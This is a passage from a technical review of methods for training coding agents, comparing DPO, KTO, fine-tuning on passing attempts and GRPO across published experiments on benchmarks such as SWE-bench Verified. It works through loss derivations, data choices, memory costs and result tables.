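|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 52.4 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 30.4 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 |

These gains are modest compared with those from fine-tuning, and the 3.4-point gain on MCP-Atlas amounts to only three of the 89 tasks Yuan and colleagues used. They did not compare their pairs with whole-trajectory pairs, so the results don't show how much the finer comparison contributed. Each label also depends on a single continuation, which may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to the decision.

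Li and colleagues made that comparison with an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and handles files. At each step of the agent's failed attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed five alternative actions and scored them along with the agent's own. Where the agent's action scored low and an alternative scored high, the agent continued from the alternative. The alternative became the preferred action only if the agent then solved the task.

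The resulting pairs covered just 16% of the steps. After DPO on them, the agent correctly answered 49.5% of 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. That score was at least five percentage points higher than with RFT, DPO on whole trajectories, or DPO on steps that Claude had scored but nobody had verified. A five-point lead is only about five questions, but the method led by at least as much on a second benchmark of 100 questions.

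For a coding agent, going back to an earlier step means restoring the repository. *SWE-Replay* (2026) does this in seconds by applying a saved file of changes, though the file may miss changes outside the repository, such as newly installed packages. Finishing the attempts takes far longer. Du and colleagues measured 15 minutes per rollout, so 21 full runs would take over five hours of environment time per task, although runs that start from a late fork would be shorter.

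### Asking a judge

A judge model can compare two actions without running either to the end, but its labels may be poor. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 forks from agents' attempts at software and machine-learning tasks, where the recorded outcomes showed which direction had been better. They asked 14 models to choose a direction without seeing what happened next. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better direction in both orders of the options, so random guessing would score 25%.

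The best model scored 59.7%. The average was 62.3% when the history already contained the decisive fact, but only 21.0% when the evidence emerged after much more work. These forks are harder than typical ones because the team removed those with an obvious answer. Even so, a judge seems least reliable on early strategic choices, where a good label could prevent the most wasted work. *SWE-Trail* (2026), a method for collecting coding trajectories, gives the judge more evidence by running two continuations from the same checkpoint. The judge then picks the one that made more progress or declares a tie.

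In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a judge to train *critics*, small models that read a coding agent's trajectory every five or ten steps and write brief advice, such as to stop repeating a failed command. They first fine-tuned critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters on advice from Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample of advice, another model rated 67% of Claude's as both correct and specific, but only 29% of the fine-tuned critic's. More than half of the critic's advice was in the right direction but too vague.

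DPO was meant to close this gap. The fine-tuned 4B critic wrote ten pieces of advice at the same point in a trajectory, and Claude picked the best and the worst. The researchers kept the pair only if the best was both correct and clear and the worst was not. They then tested the critic with six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified:

| Coding agent | No critic | Fine-tuned 4B critic | Critic after DPO | Gain from DPO |
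|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 5.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 3.6 |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 0.6 |

DPO raised the score every time, although a gain of 0.6 points is only three tasks. With GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini, the 8B critic scored higher with fine-tuning alone than the 4B critic did after DPO. Gandhi and colleagues reported the better of the two advice intervals for each entry, which inflates the scores somewhat.

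In this experiment, DPO trained only the critic, not the coding agents. *Davinci-Tool* did not train a coding agent either. Of these studies, only *SEAlign* tests single-decision pairs on the model that writes the patch.

### Where should the rejected example come from?

The rejected example can come from the current policy, an older version of it or another model. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that shows why this matters. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the preferred responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. If developers draw the two independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

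$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO trains a model toward any trait that is more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, even if that trait is unrelated to quality.

Suppose both actions in a pair come from the same policy $\pi$, and action $y$ leads to success with probability $s(y)$. Then $y$ appears as the preferred action in proportion to $\pi(y)\,s(y)$ and as the rejected action in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(1-s(y))$. The ratio of the two is $s(y)/(1-s(y))$, which depends only on the chance of success because $\pi(y)$ cancels. If a teacher supplies the preferred actions and the student supplies the rejected ones, the ratio has an extra factor, $\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)/\pi_{\text{student}}(y)$. This factor is large for anything typical of the teacher, such as a stock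 phrase or a long explanation before each command, so the student can reduce the loss by copying these habits without getting better at fixing bugs.

*SEAlign* takes both the preferred and the rejected actions from teachers, so its pairs don't contrast a teacher with the student. But if one of its two teachers passes more often, that teacher's style will still be more common among the preferred actions. The rejected actions may also be mistakes that the student would never make.

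Length can mislead DPO even when both trajectories in a pair come from the same policy. An agent stuck in a loop produces a long failure, so DPO may teach it to submit early rather than to avoid loops. Developers can limit this by pairing attempts of similar length. In *Davinci-Tool*, the preferred and rejected decisions were nearly equal in length, averaging 68 and 70 tokens.

Failed attempts from an older version of the agent are close to its current style, but they go out of date. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm in the loss can let the rejected response dominate training. If the agent now makes an old mistake once in 1,000 attempts, reducing that to once in 100,000 would hardly affect its success rate. But it would widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by 4.6, as much as raising the probability of a good action from 1% to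 100%.

The usual remedy is to sample new attempts after each round of training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which developers run the current policy several times on each task, pair the best attempt with the worst, apply DPO and repeat with the updated policy. In *SEAlign*, however, adding 50% more data from the student's own attempts lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite from 17.7% to 16.3%, a difference of four tasks.

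The choice of rejected example may matter less than the quality of the preferred one. When Pan, Cai and colleagues trained a chat model on better preferred answers, while keeping the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers about the same, its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose by 7 to 9 points. Changing only the rejected answers changed the score by about one point. They also showed that DPO comes close to plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers when those answers are fixed and the rejected ones are freshly sampled from the current policy. If this carries over to coding agents, pairing a teacher's passes with the student's latest failures may add little to RFT.

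Preferred examples may also teach the student little if they differ too much from what it would produce itself. *P²-DPO* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, argues that the gradient vanishes for responses that the reference model would almost never produce. This can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of 0.5. But an unlikely response has a lot of room to become more likely, so the margin can grow quickly and the weight can shrink while the response is still rare. Li and colleagues' check helps here because it keeps a teacher's action only if the student can complete the task from that point.

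### Holding two trajectories in memory

RFT can process one trajectory at a time. In DPO, the weight on a pair depends on both trajectories, so a straightforward implementation keeps the intermediate results for both in GPU memory until it has computed the gradient. That means about 40,000 tokens for two trajectories of *SEAlign*'s average length and 76,000 for two of CoderForge's median length.

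DPO also needs the probability of each trajectory under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues computed these probabilities before training to avoid keeping a second model in memory. They still processed only one pair per GPU at a time, with a limit of 24,576 tokens.

Because of the form of the gradient, developers can also compute both log-probabilities first, without storing the intermediate results, to get the weight, and then process the two trajectories one after the other. This needs about as much memory as RFT, but more computation.

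Single-decision pairs save less memory than you might expect from their short actions, because the model still has to process the history before the decision. That history averaged about 3,340 tokens in *Davinci-Tool*. A coding agent's fortieth turn may come after 20,000 tokens of commands and output, and the gradient depends on how the model processed all of them.

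## Does training on preferences beat fine-tuning on passing attempts?

Three studies compared preference training with fine-tuning on passing attempts for models that fix GitHub issues, and their results differ. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Dev*, found fine-tuning on passing attempts slightly better, while Da, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-RLVR*, found DPO slightly better. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, report that their preference-training method, EntroPO, scored six to eight points higher than fine-tuning on passing attempts.

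| | Wang and colleagues | Da and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | a 7B model | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Preference method | KTO; OREO | DPO | DPO; KTO, both with an entropy term |
| SWE-bench Verified, imitation | 18.0% | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, preferences | 17.2%; 17.0% | 22.4% | 49.8%; 51.6% |
| What the preference runs had besides failures | nothing | attempts made with hints | 4,578 more tasks |

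The last row accounts for at least part of the disagreement. Preference training won only where it also had something else to learn from.

### Good and bad attempts without pairs

Wang and colleagues did not test DPO. They tested KTO, a relative of DPO that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, and OREO, an offline reinforcement-learning method that also learns to estimate how promising each step is. Neither method needs pairs. KTO takes one trajectory at a time, labelled good or bad, and compares it with a moving reference point instead of with another trajectory:

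$$u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} - z\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma(u) & \text{if } \tau \text{ passes} \\ 1-\sigma(-u) & \text{if } \tau \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

The number $z$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model on average. Training raises the log-probability of a pass relative to this average and lowers that of a failure. (The full version can also give passes and failures different weights.)

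KTO makes failed attempts less likely even when every attempt at a task fails. This is not necessarily an advantage, since such updates harmed training in Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments. A clearer benefit is that KTO uses less memory, because it doesn't have to process two long trajectories together. Yu and colleagues ran most of their detailed tests with KTO for this reason.

The two losses also differ in which examples they emphasize. The weight on a KTO example is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which peaks at $u=0$ and shrinks in both directions. With $\beta=0.1$, a trajectory whose log-probability ratio is 50 above or below the reference point has less than 3% of the maximum weight. DPO puts the most weight on the pairs the model gets most wrong. KTO should therefore be less affected by a few wrong labels, but it can also almost stop penalizing a failed trajectory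 that the model has come to favor.

Wang and colleagues collected about 2,300 passing trajectories for their comparison by running DeepSeek-V3 in OpenHands with limits of 30 turns and 32,000 tokens. RFT scored 16.2% with 1,000 of them and 18.0% with 2,000. With 1,800 trajectories, KTO scored 17.2% and OREO 17.0%. By linear interpolation, RFT would score 17.6% with 1,800, solving two more of the 500 tasks than KTO and three more than OREO.

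The choice of data may have hurt the preference methods' results. All the good examples came from the teacher, DeepSeek-V3, while the bad ones came partly from the teacher and partly from the model being trained. The model can therefore reduce its loss by imitating the teacher's style. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's own failures added noise and that the teacher's successes lacked variety.

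They also tried combining the methods by using some of the 2,300 passes for RFT and the rest for OREO. Every mixture scored lower than RFT on all 2,300, which reached 21.2%. But each pass used for OREO was taken away from RFT, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding OREO to RFT on all 2,300 passes would improve the score.

The 21.2% is puzzling because going from 2,000 trajectories to 2,300 should not add 3.2 points. Some other setting probably differed between the two experiments, and it would have affected the score at least three times as much as the choice between RFT, KTO and OREO.

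### More trajectories mattered more than the loss

The number of trajectories had a much larger effect than the training method. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on untested trajectories, removing only those that ran out of turns. The model scored 13.0% with 574 trajectories and 22.8% with 16,639, a gain of about two points per doubling. A 32B model trained on the largest set reached 34.0%.

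Filtering trajectories by tests raised the score by about one percentage point when the number of trajectories stayed the same. A 7B model that already scored 13.6% averaged 15.9% after training on 900 passing trajectories and 14.7% after training on 900 random ones, with three training runs for each.

The student trained on the 2,300 passing trajectories scored 21.2%, within 1.6 points of the one trained on more than seven times as many untested trajectories. Filtering with tests therefore saves a lot of training time. A developer with plenty of attempts but no reliable tests could still get most of the benefit by training on all of them, at least with a student this weak.

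### Hints after failed attempts

Da and colleagues wanted more successes on tasks that their model kept failing. They used 817 tasks from 27 repositories and a simplified version of Agentless, a scaffold with a fixed routine in which the model first picks the place to edit and then writes the edit. The model does not choose its own commands, so the results may not carry over to agents that do. Training went as follows:

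1. The model attempted each task several times, and the tests graded the patches.
2. For failed attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a hint after seeing the issue, the human fix and the error output. The hint contained a plan, a comment on what the error called for, and the file to change, usually with a line number or function name.
3. The model started again with the hint in its instructions, which also told it to explain its reasoning as if it had no hint.
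4. The team paired each success with an unhinted failure on the same task. This gave 4,093 pairs, or 8,186 trajectories, some of which Claude had produced itself.
5. They fine-tuned the model on a fifth of the passing trajectories, choosing only unhinted ones, and then applied DPO to all the pairs.

Even with a plan and a location as hints, the share of successful rollouts rose only from 16.9% to 20.3%.

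| Training | Without hinted attempts | With hinted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 20.8% | 16.8% |
| Brief fine-tuning, then DPO | 19.8% | 22.4% |

The untrained model scored 9.4%, so all four trained versions improved a good deal. The best DPO score is 1.6 points, or eight tasks, above the best RFT score. Da and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for each of these two scores. That figure is probably not a standard deviation, because it matches the 95% margin of error for a single run on 500 tasks. Either way, the gap could easily be due to chance.

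Without hints, DPO scored a point lower than RFT, and this is the closest the study comes to comparing them on the same data. Any advantage DPO had appeared only with the hinted attempts.

Adding hinted attempts to RFT lowered its score by four points, which Da and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the hint prompt. In a hinted attempt, the model can go straight to the right file because the hint named it, then give reasons that would not have led it there. A model trained to imitate such attempts learns to choose a file before it has the evidence, but it gets no hint to guide that choice during the benchmark.

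DPO should be vulnerable to the same problem, since hinted attempts appear only on the preferred side of its pairs. The effect may have been smaller because DPO changed the model less. It made one pass over the data, compared with five for RFT, and used a tenth of the learning rate. It also started from a model that had already been trained on unhinted successes.

Imitation can still profit from help of this kind, as it did with Lv and colleagues' general advice.

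### New tasks along with a new loss

Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned four models on successful attempts by a teacher, GLM-4.5, at SWE-smith tasks. Each fine-tuned model and the teacher then attempted a further 4,578 tasks from R2E-Gym, and the tests sorted the results into passes and failures. The DPO variant trained on pairs of these and the KTO variant on single labelled trajectories, both with an added entropy term that encourages variety. The scores on SWE-bench Verified are averages over three runs:

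| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned | With DPO variant | With KTO variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7% | 43.8% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 51.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% |

Both variants improved every model. The standard deviations were at most 0.8 points, so Qwen3-Coder's gain of 30 to 39 tasks is too large to be sampling noise. On SWE-bench Lite, the same model gained about ten points.

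The cause is much less certain, because several things changed together. The preference stage added thousands of new tasks, which came from real commits instead of artificial bugs. It also added the student's own attempts, more teacher attempts and more training. Yu and colleagues don't report fine-tuning the same model on only the passing attempts at the new tasks, which would have served as a control.

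Its result is hard to predict. Huang and colleagues' weaker model improved more from training on its own passing attempts than Qwen3-Coder did from either variant, but their stronger model didn't improve at all. The new tasks could therefore explain all of EntroPO's lead over fine-tuning or almost none of it.

Yu and colleagues also capped training trajectories at 18,000 tokens to fit the GPUs' memory, although the finished agents could use up to 131,072. Long attempts, which may contain the most instructive failures, therefore had less influence on training.

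### Labels for parts of an attempt

In these studies, no preference method applied to whole trajectories clearly beat imitation on the same data. Wang and colleagues found that KTO and OREO did slightly worse than RFT, and Da and colleagues found the same for DPO without hints. Slinko and colleagues found that failed attempts can also help without any preference loss when the harmful steps are masked.

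Preference training has done better when each label covers a smaller part of an attempt, as with the single-decision pairs in *SEAlign* and the verified steps in Li and colleagues' work.

The largest comparison of this kind is in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It used 125,528 trajectories from professional engineers' everyday work with a coding assistant. No tests were available, so a judge model decided whether each user reply approved or rejected what the assistant had just done, with "No, revert it" counting as a rejection. Excluding the opening requests, the judge labelled 20.0% of replies negative, 3.5% positive and the rest neutral.

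Such data would be hard to turn into pairs because each request normally occurs only once. The team therefore applied KTO to *spans*, each covering the assistant's whole response to one user request. The loss makes approved spans more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the model learns from neutral spans by ordinary imitation. Because so few labels are positive, the main difference from plain fine-tuning is that the model learns to avoid what users rejected.

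| Benchmark | Imitating everything | KTO on spans |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% |
| Aone-bench (internal) | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| OctoBench (following instructions) | 62.3% | 67.4% |

Both methods used the same conversations, so extra data cannot explain this lead. The model also behaved better in failed attempts. A judge scored its behavior there 34.5% higher on efficiency, which includes avoiding pointless retries.

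The baseline also imitates rejected work, so it is not RFT. When the team tried removing bad data, discarding whole trajectories with a bad outcome brought no significant gain, and ignoring only the rejected spans lowered the average over three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those spans 80% of the normal weight raised the average to 44.4%, but giving them 50% lowered it to 35.1%. This irregular pattern suggests that training noise could amount to several points. The published scores are also somewhat optimistic because they come from each method's best checkpoint.

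This is still the best evidence that a preference loss can improve a coding agent more than imitation does with the same data. But it comes from user feedback on individual requests, and the advantage may be smaller when each whole attempt gets only one test result.

Finer labels do not guarantee an improvement. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) had coding agents state their current theory of a bug's cause whenever it changed, then used DPO to train a model on 2,551 pairs of possible next theories. On 60 held-out choices built in the same way as the training pairs, DPO corrected four wrong answers without making any correct ones wrong, but it changed nothing on 91 deliberately difficult choices. Wei suspects the cause was a lack of variety in the training pairs, 1,825 of which came from a single family of generators.

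### Preferences as a second stage

In most of the successful experiments, preference training followed imitation instead of replacing it. Work outside coding agents suggests that the order matters for weak models. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested DPO on chemistry problems with and without a round of RFT beforehand:

| Model | Start | DPO only | RFT, then DPO |
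|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.0% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

DPO alone gave the smaller model only about half of the full gain. Both cases used nearly the same number of pairs, so a shortage of data does not explain the difference. The larger model hardly benefited from either recipe.

DPO can also fail where imitation works. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes models that fill a gap in existing code with a single response. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone matched ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference term that also uses the rejected answers. DPO collapsed on the same pairs. The suggested reason is that DPO rewards any move away from the rejected answer, including writing past the end of the gap. Imitation shows the model exactly where to stop. A coding agent also has to learn when to stop, but it has many turns to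 notice an error, so the risk may be smaller.

Other results favor using failures. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code. Fine-tuning on only the good responses did significantly worse than GRPO at every size. DPO, which also used bad responses, gave good results at medium and large sizes with much less compute than GRPO.

In direct comparisons of the two preference losses, KTO has tended to do at least as well as DPO. KTO beat DPO by 0.3 to 1.8 points on three of the four models that Yu and colleagues trained. *Bathys* (2026) also found KTO stronger and more stable for agents that search the web. Both methods used the same pool of attempts in that comparison, but DPO could use it only as pairs, so the gap reflects the form of the data as well as the loss.

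### Why a stronger contrast can backfire

The theoretical results are also mixed. In *Learning from Failures*, Sarangi and Sinha (2026) analysed losses that combine imitating successes with contrasting successes and failures. The contrast terms are simpler relatives of DPO's, and the analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. For a single decision, they proved that the combined loss does at least as well as imitation alone if the contrast term uses a large enough margin and the imitation term has enough weight. With a small margin, the combined loss can do worse.

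This guarantee does not hold when one decision leads to another. Sarangi and Sinha constructed a multi-step problem in which imitation alone beats the combination for every margin and weight.

For example, suppose an agent starts half of its attempts by reproducing the bug and half by editing the code immediately. Attempts that start with an edit pass 50% of the time, whatever the agent does next. Attempts that start by reproducing the bug pass whenever the agent reads the output correctly and fail otherwise, but it reads the output correctly only 30% of the time.

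An agent that imitates the passes perfectly will reproduce the bug in 37.5% of attempts, because 37.5% of the passes began that way. It also learns to read the output correctly, as all of those passes did. Its success rate becomes 0.375 × 100% + 0.625 × 50%, or about 69%.

A strong contrast at the first step instead moves nearly all attempts to editing immediately, because in the old attempts that worked more often than reproducing the bug. The agent also learns to read the output correctly but rarely gets to use that skill, and its success rate stays near 50%.

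In the training data, the label on an early decision, such as whether to reproduce the bug, depends on how well the old agent followed it up. Pairs that compare single decisions can therefore become outdated as the agent changes, even if their labels were accurate for the agent that produced them. If reproducing the bug has become the better choice, new attempts collected after each round of training would show this, provided that the agent still sometimes tries it.

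### Does DPO make an agent's attempts too similar?

An agent that always takes the same approach gains little from a second attempt, and running it again gives its developers little new data. DPO can reduce the variety of approaches because it magnifies small differences in success. Suppose two approaches to a bug pass 60% and 50% of the time, and the model uses them equally often. Fine-tuning on the passing attempts would lead a model that imitated them perfectly to use the first approach 1.2 times as often as the second.

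The formula that Pan, Cai and colleagues derived gives a very different ratio for DPO. If both attempts in each pair come from the same policy, DPO multiplies each approach's probability by its odds of success raised to the power $1/\beta$. The odds here are 1.5 and 1, so with $\beta=0.1$ the ratio becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The agent passes more often on its first attempt but almost stops using an approach that worked half the time. If that approach is the only one that works for some bugs, pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises.

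Likelihood displacement can further reduce the variety of a model's outputs. In tests on a small chat model, Pythia-410M, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the lost probability went to outputs that already had high probability.

#### The entropy term

Yu and colleagues try to preserve variety by adding a reward for entropy to the objective from which DPO derives. Entropy, $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\log \pi(\tau \mid x)]$, is high when the policy spreads its probability over many trajectories. The new objective is

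$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[r(x,\tau)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. Writing out the KL divergence and the entropy and collecting the logarithms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,\tau) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x) - \zeta \log \pi(\tau \mid x) \big], \qquad \zeta = \beta + \lambda$$

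Maximising this, on the condition that the probabilities add up to one, leads to

$$\pi^*(\tau \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)^{\beta/\zeta} \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,\tau)}{\zeta}\Big)$$

The only new feature is the exponent $\beta/\zeta$, which is less than 1 and flattens the reference model's distribution. Yu and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.11$. If the reference model produces one correct solution four times as often as another, the optimal policy under DPO's original objective keeps the ratio at 4 to 1, while the new objective reduces it to about 3.5 to 1. The effect is larger for whole trajectories because their probabilities can differ far more.

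The remaining steps are the same as for DPO. Solving for the reward and subtracting the failure's reward from the pass's removes $Z(x)$. The new margin can be written as

$$M = \zeta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^- \mid x)}\right] + \lambda\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau^- \mid x)\right]$$

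The first part is DPO's usual margin with $\zeta$ in place of $\beta$. The second part is a fixed offset for each pair, which can be positive or negative. If the reference model assigns a higher probability to the pass than to the failure, the pair starts with a positive margin and gets less weight. If the pass was less likely, the pair gets more weight. Training therefore concentrates on successes that the model would rarely produce. The derivation assumes that the environment always responds the same way to the same commands, which is only roughly true of software tests.

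The head start also depends heavily on length. Suppose the log-probability of each token averages −0.2, and the passing attempt has 4,000 tokens while the failing one has 6,000. Their log-probabilities are −800 and −1,200, so the pair starts with a margin of 0.01 × 400 = 4 and a weight of 0.018. If the lengths are swapped, the margin is −4 and the weight is 0.982. Ordinary DPO starts both pairs at a weight of 0.5.

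EntroPO therefore gives little weight to pairs in which the failed attempt is much longer than the passing one, such as those where the agent got stuck in a loop. With DPO, these pairs could train the model to submit early. Part of the improvement may come from down-weighting them rather than from greater variety, and testing a length correction alone would help separate the two effects.

#### What the diversity measurements found

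To measure variety, Yu and colleagues ran each task ten times and compared all 45 pairs of attempts. They represented an attempt by the internal state of a Qwen3-4B model at its last token and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction:

| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Plain multi-turn DPO | 0.913 |
| DPO with the entropy term | 0.864 |
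| Plain multi-turn KTO | 0.905 |
| KTO with the entropy term | 0.872 |

The entropy term made attempts less alike under both losses. Without a figure for the fine-tuned model before preference training, the measurements don't show whether plain DPO had reduced variety. Similarity at the last token may also depend more on how attempts end than on how the patches differ.

Yu and colleagues also compared the success rates of plain and entropy-enhanced DPO, using Qwen3-Coder-30B. This is a cleaner test than their comparison with fine-tuning because both versions went through a preference stage. They published the results as curves without exact scores. Entropy-enhanced DPO was ahead with a single attempt, and its lead grew as attempts increased to 16. Plain DPO still beat the fine-tuned model. In a related test with KTO, raising the sampling temperature, which makes the agent's choices more random,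 did not produce the same benefit, and performance fell above 0.9.

Preference training does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trained agents for formal reasoning, the fine-tuned 4B model and its DPO counterpart solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. Only the DPO model solved another 25, and only the fine-tuned model solved another eight. DPO's gains came mostly from solving the same problems more reliably.

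Variety is useful only if something can pick out the best attempt. Yu and colleagues built a selector that discards unfinished attempts, those that fail regression tests and those that a trained verifier considers almost certainly wrong. Choosing among 16 attempts in this way raised the KTO variant from 51.6% to 59.4%. For the final choice, however, the selector takes the longest remaining attempt on SWE-bench Verified and the shortest on SWE-bench Lite. On Lite, the shortest attempt scored 49.2% and the longest 47.3%, so a different rule for each benchmark makes the results look somewhat better than a developer could expect on new tasks. (They also claim an advantage over online reinforcement learning, based on leaderboard entries with different setups.)

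The verifier learns from the same passing and failing attempts as the agent. Da and colleagues also trained a separate model on their data, to rank 32 patches for each task. Choosing patches this way raised the score of their DPO model from 22.4% to 27.8%, a gain more than three times the gap between DPO and RFT. At least one of the 32 patches was correct on 38.4% of the tasks, so the ranking model achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

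## What does GRPO need to train a coding agent, and what has it gained?

GRPO needs partly solvable tasks, running environments and reliable tests, as the run by Golubev and colleagues shows. The run raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 39.0% without a teacher model.

### One run from start to finish

The team trained on the 7,249 SWE-rebench tasks that remained after filtering. To keep the tasks within the model's reach, they had kept only those whose human fix changed at most seven files and fewer than 500 lines. Tests that require guessing a name would have produced groups with almost no passes. Flaky tests can do more damage, because they can make the update push hardest against a correct solution. Suppose all ten attempts at a task are correct but one fails by chance. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the failed attempt gets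 an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33 each.

The team then ran a round of RFT. The untrained model attempted each task ten times, with a worked example in its instructions to improve its formatting. Of roughly 72,500 attempts, 6,548 (9%) passed. The team trained the model once on the passing attempts, without the worked example, and its score rose to 20.5%.

This round also made GRPO more productive, because fewer groups would have no passing attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks with at least one pass in ten attempts rose from 31.0% to 43.0%.

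Reinforcement learning with DAPO then ran for more than 100 iterations. In each one, the current model made ten attempts at every sampled task, and the team used the graded attempts for two to eight updates. When progress levelled off, they moved to a second stage with longer attempts and fewer, better-chosen tasks:

| Setting | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks available | 7,249 | 2,028 |
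| Tasks per iteration | 300 | 100 |
| Context length (tokens) | 65,000 | 131,000 |
| Turn limit | 40 | 80 |
| Turn at which the length penalty begins | 10 | 10 |
| Upper clipping limit | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |

For the second stage, the team dropped tasks that the model had never solved and those it had solved at least two thirds of the time.

In the first stage, the length penalty deducts 1/30 of a point for every turn after the tenth. A passing attempt of 25 turns scores 0.5, and one that uses all 40 turns scores 0, the same as an attempt that fails within ten turns. The second stage doubled the turn limit but kept the same threshold, so the penalty fell to 1/70 of a point per turn. Attempts then became much longer, perhaps partly because of the lower penalty.

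Dropping the never-solved tasks should also have reduced the number of groups in which every attempt fails. In those groups, the agent learns from the penalty only to give up sooner.

The team tested each version on SWE-bench Verified and on two monthly sets of SWE-rebench tasks that they had kept out of training. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@10:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
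|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% / 31.0% | 14.5% / 40.0% | 14.6% / 36.6% |
| After RFT | 20.5% / 43.0% | 22.5% / 45.0% | 21.0% / 43.9% |
| After stage 1 | 35.7% / 54.6% | 36.5% / 55.0% | 31.2% / 53.7% |
| After stage 2 | 39.0% / 58.4% | 35.0% / 52.5% | 31.7% / 53.7% |

Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came in the first stage, and it carried over to the held-out tasks. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on SWE-rebench. SWE-rebench's monthly sets have only about 40 tasks each, judging by the pass@10 figures, so a gain of that size might not show up. The final model also had twice as much context during testing as the two intermediate versions, which may account for some of the 3.3 points.

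Pass@10 on SWE-bench Verified rose by 15.4 points, or 77 tasks, during reinforcement learning. The agent therefore began to solve tasks that the RFT model had rarely or never solved, in addition to repeating its usual successes more reliably. The finished agent nearly matched the much larger DeepSeek-V3-0324 in the same scaffold.

These results don't compare RFT and GRPO on equal terms. Reinforcement learning started from the RFT model and used at least 100,000 further attempts.

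### Starting without a supervised stage

Two teams skipped the supervised stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-32B, using the same 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. Together AI and the Agentica project trained DeepSWE (*DeepSWE*, 2025), and Cao, Li and colleagues trained SA-SWE-32B (*SkyRL-Agent*, 2025).

| | Golubev and colleagues | DeepSWE | SA-SWE-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
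| Supervised first stage | RFT on its own passes | none | none |
| Attempts per task in a group | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Hardware | 128 H200 GPUs | 64 H100 GPUs for six days | 4,601 H100 GPU-hours |
| Context in the final test (tokens) | 131,000 | 64,000 | 40,000 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.4% → 39.0% | 23% → 42.2% | 24.4% → 39.4% |

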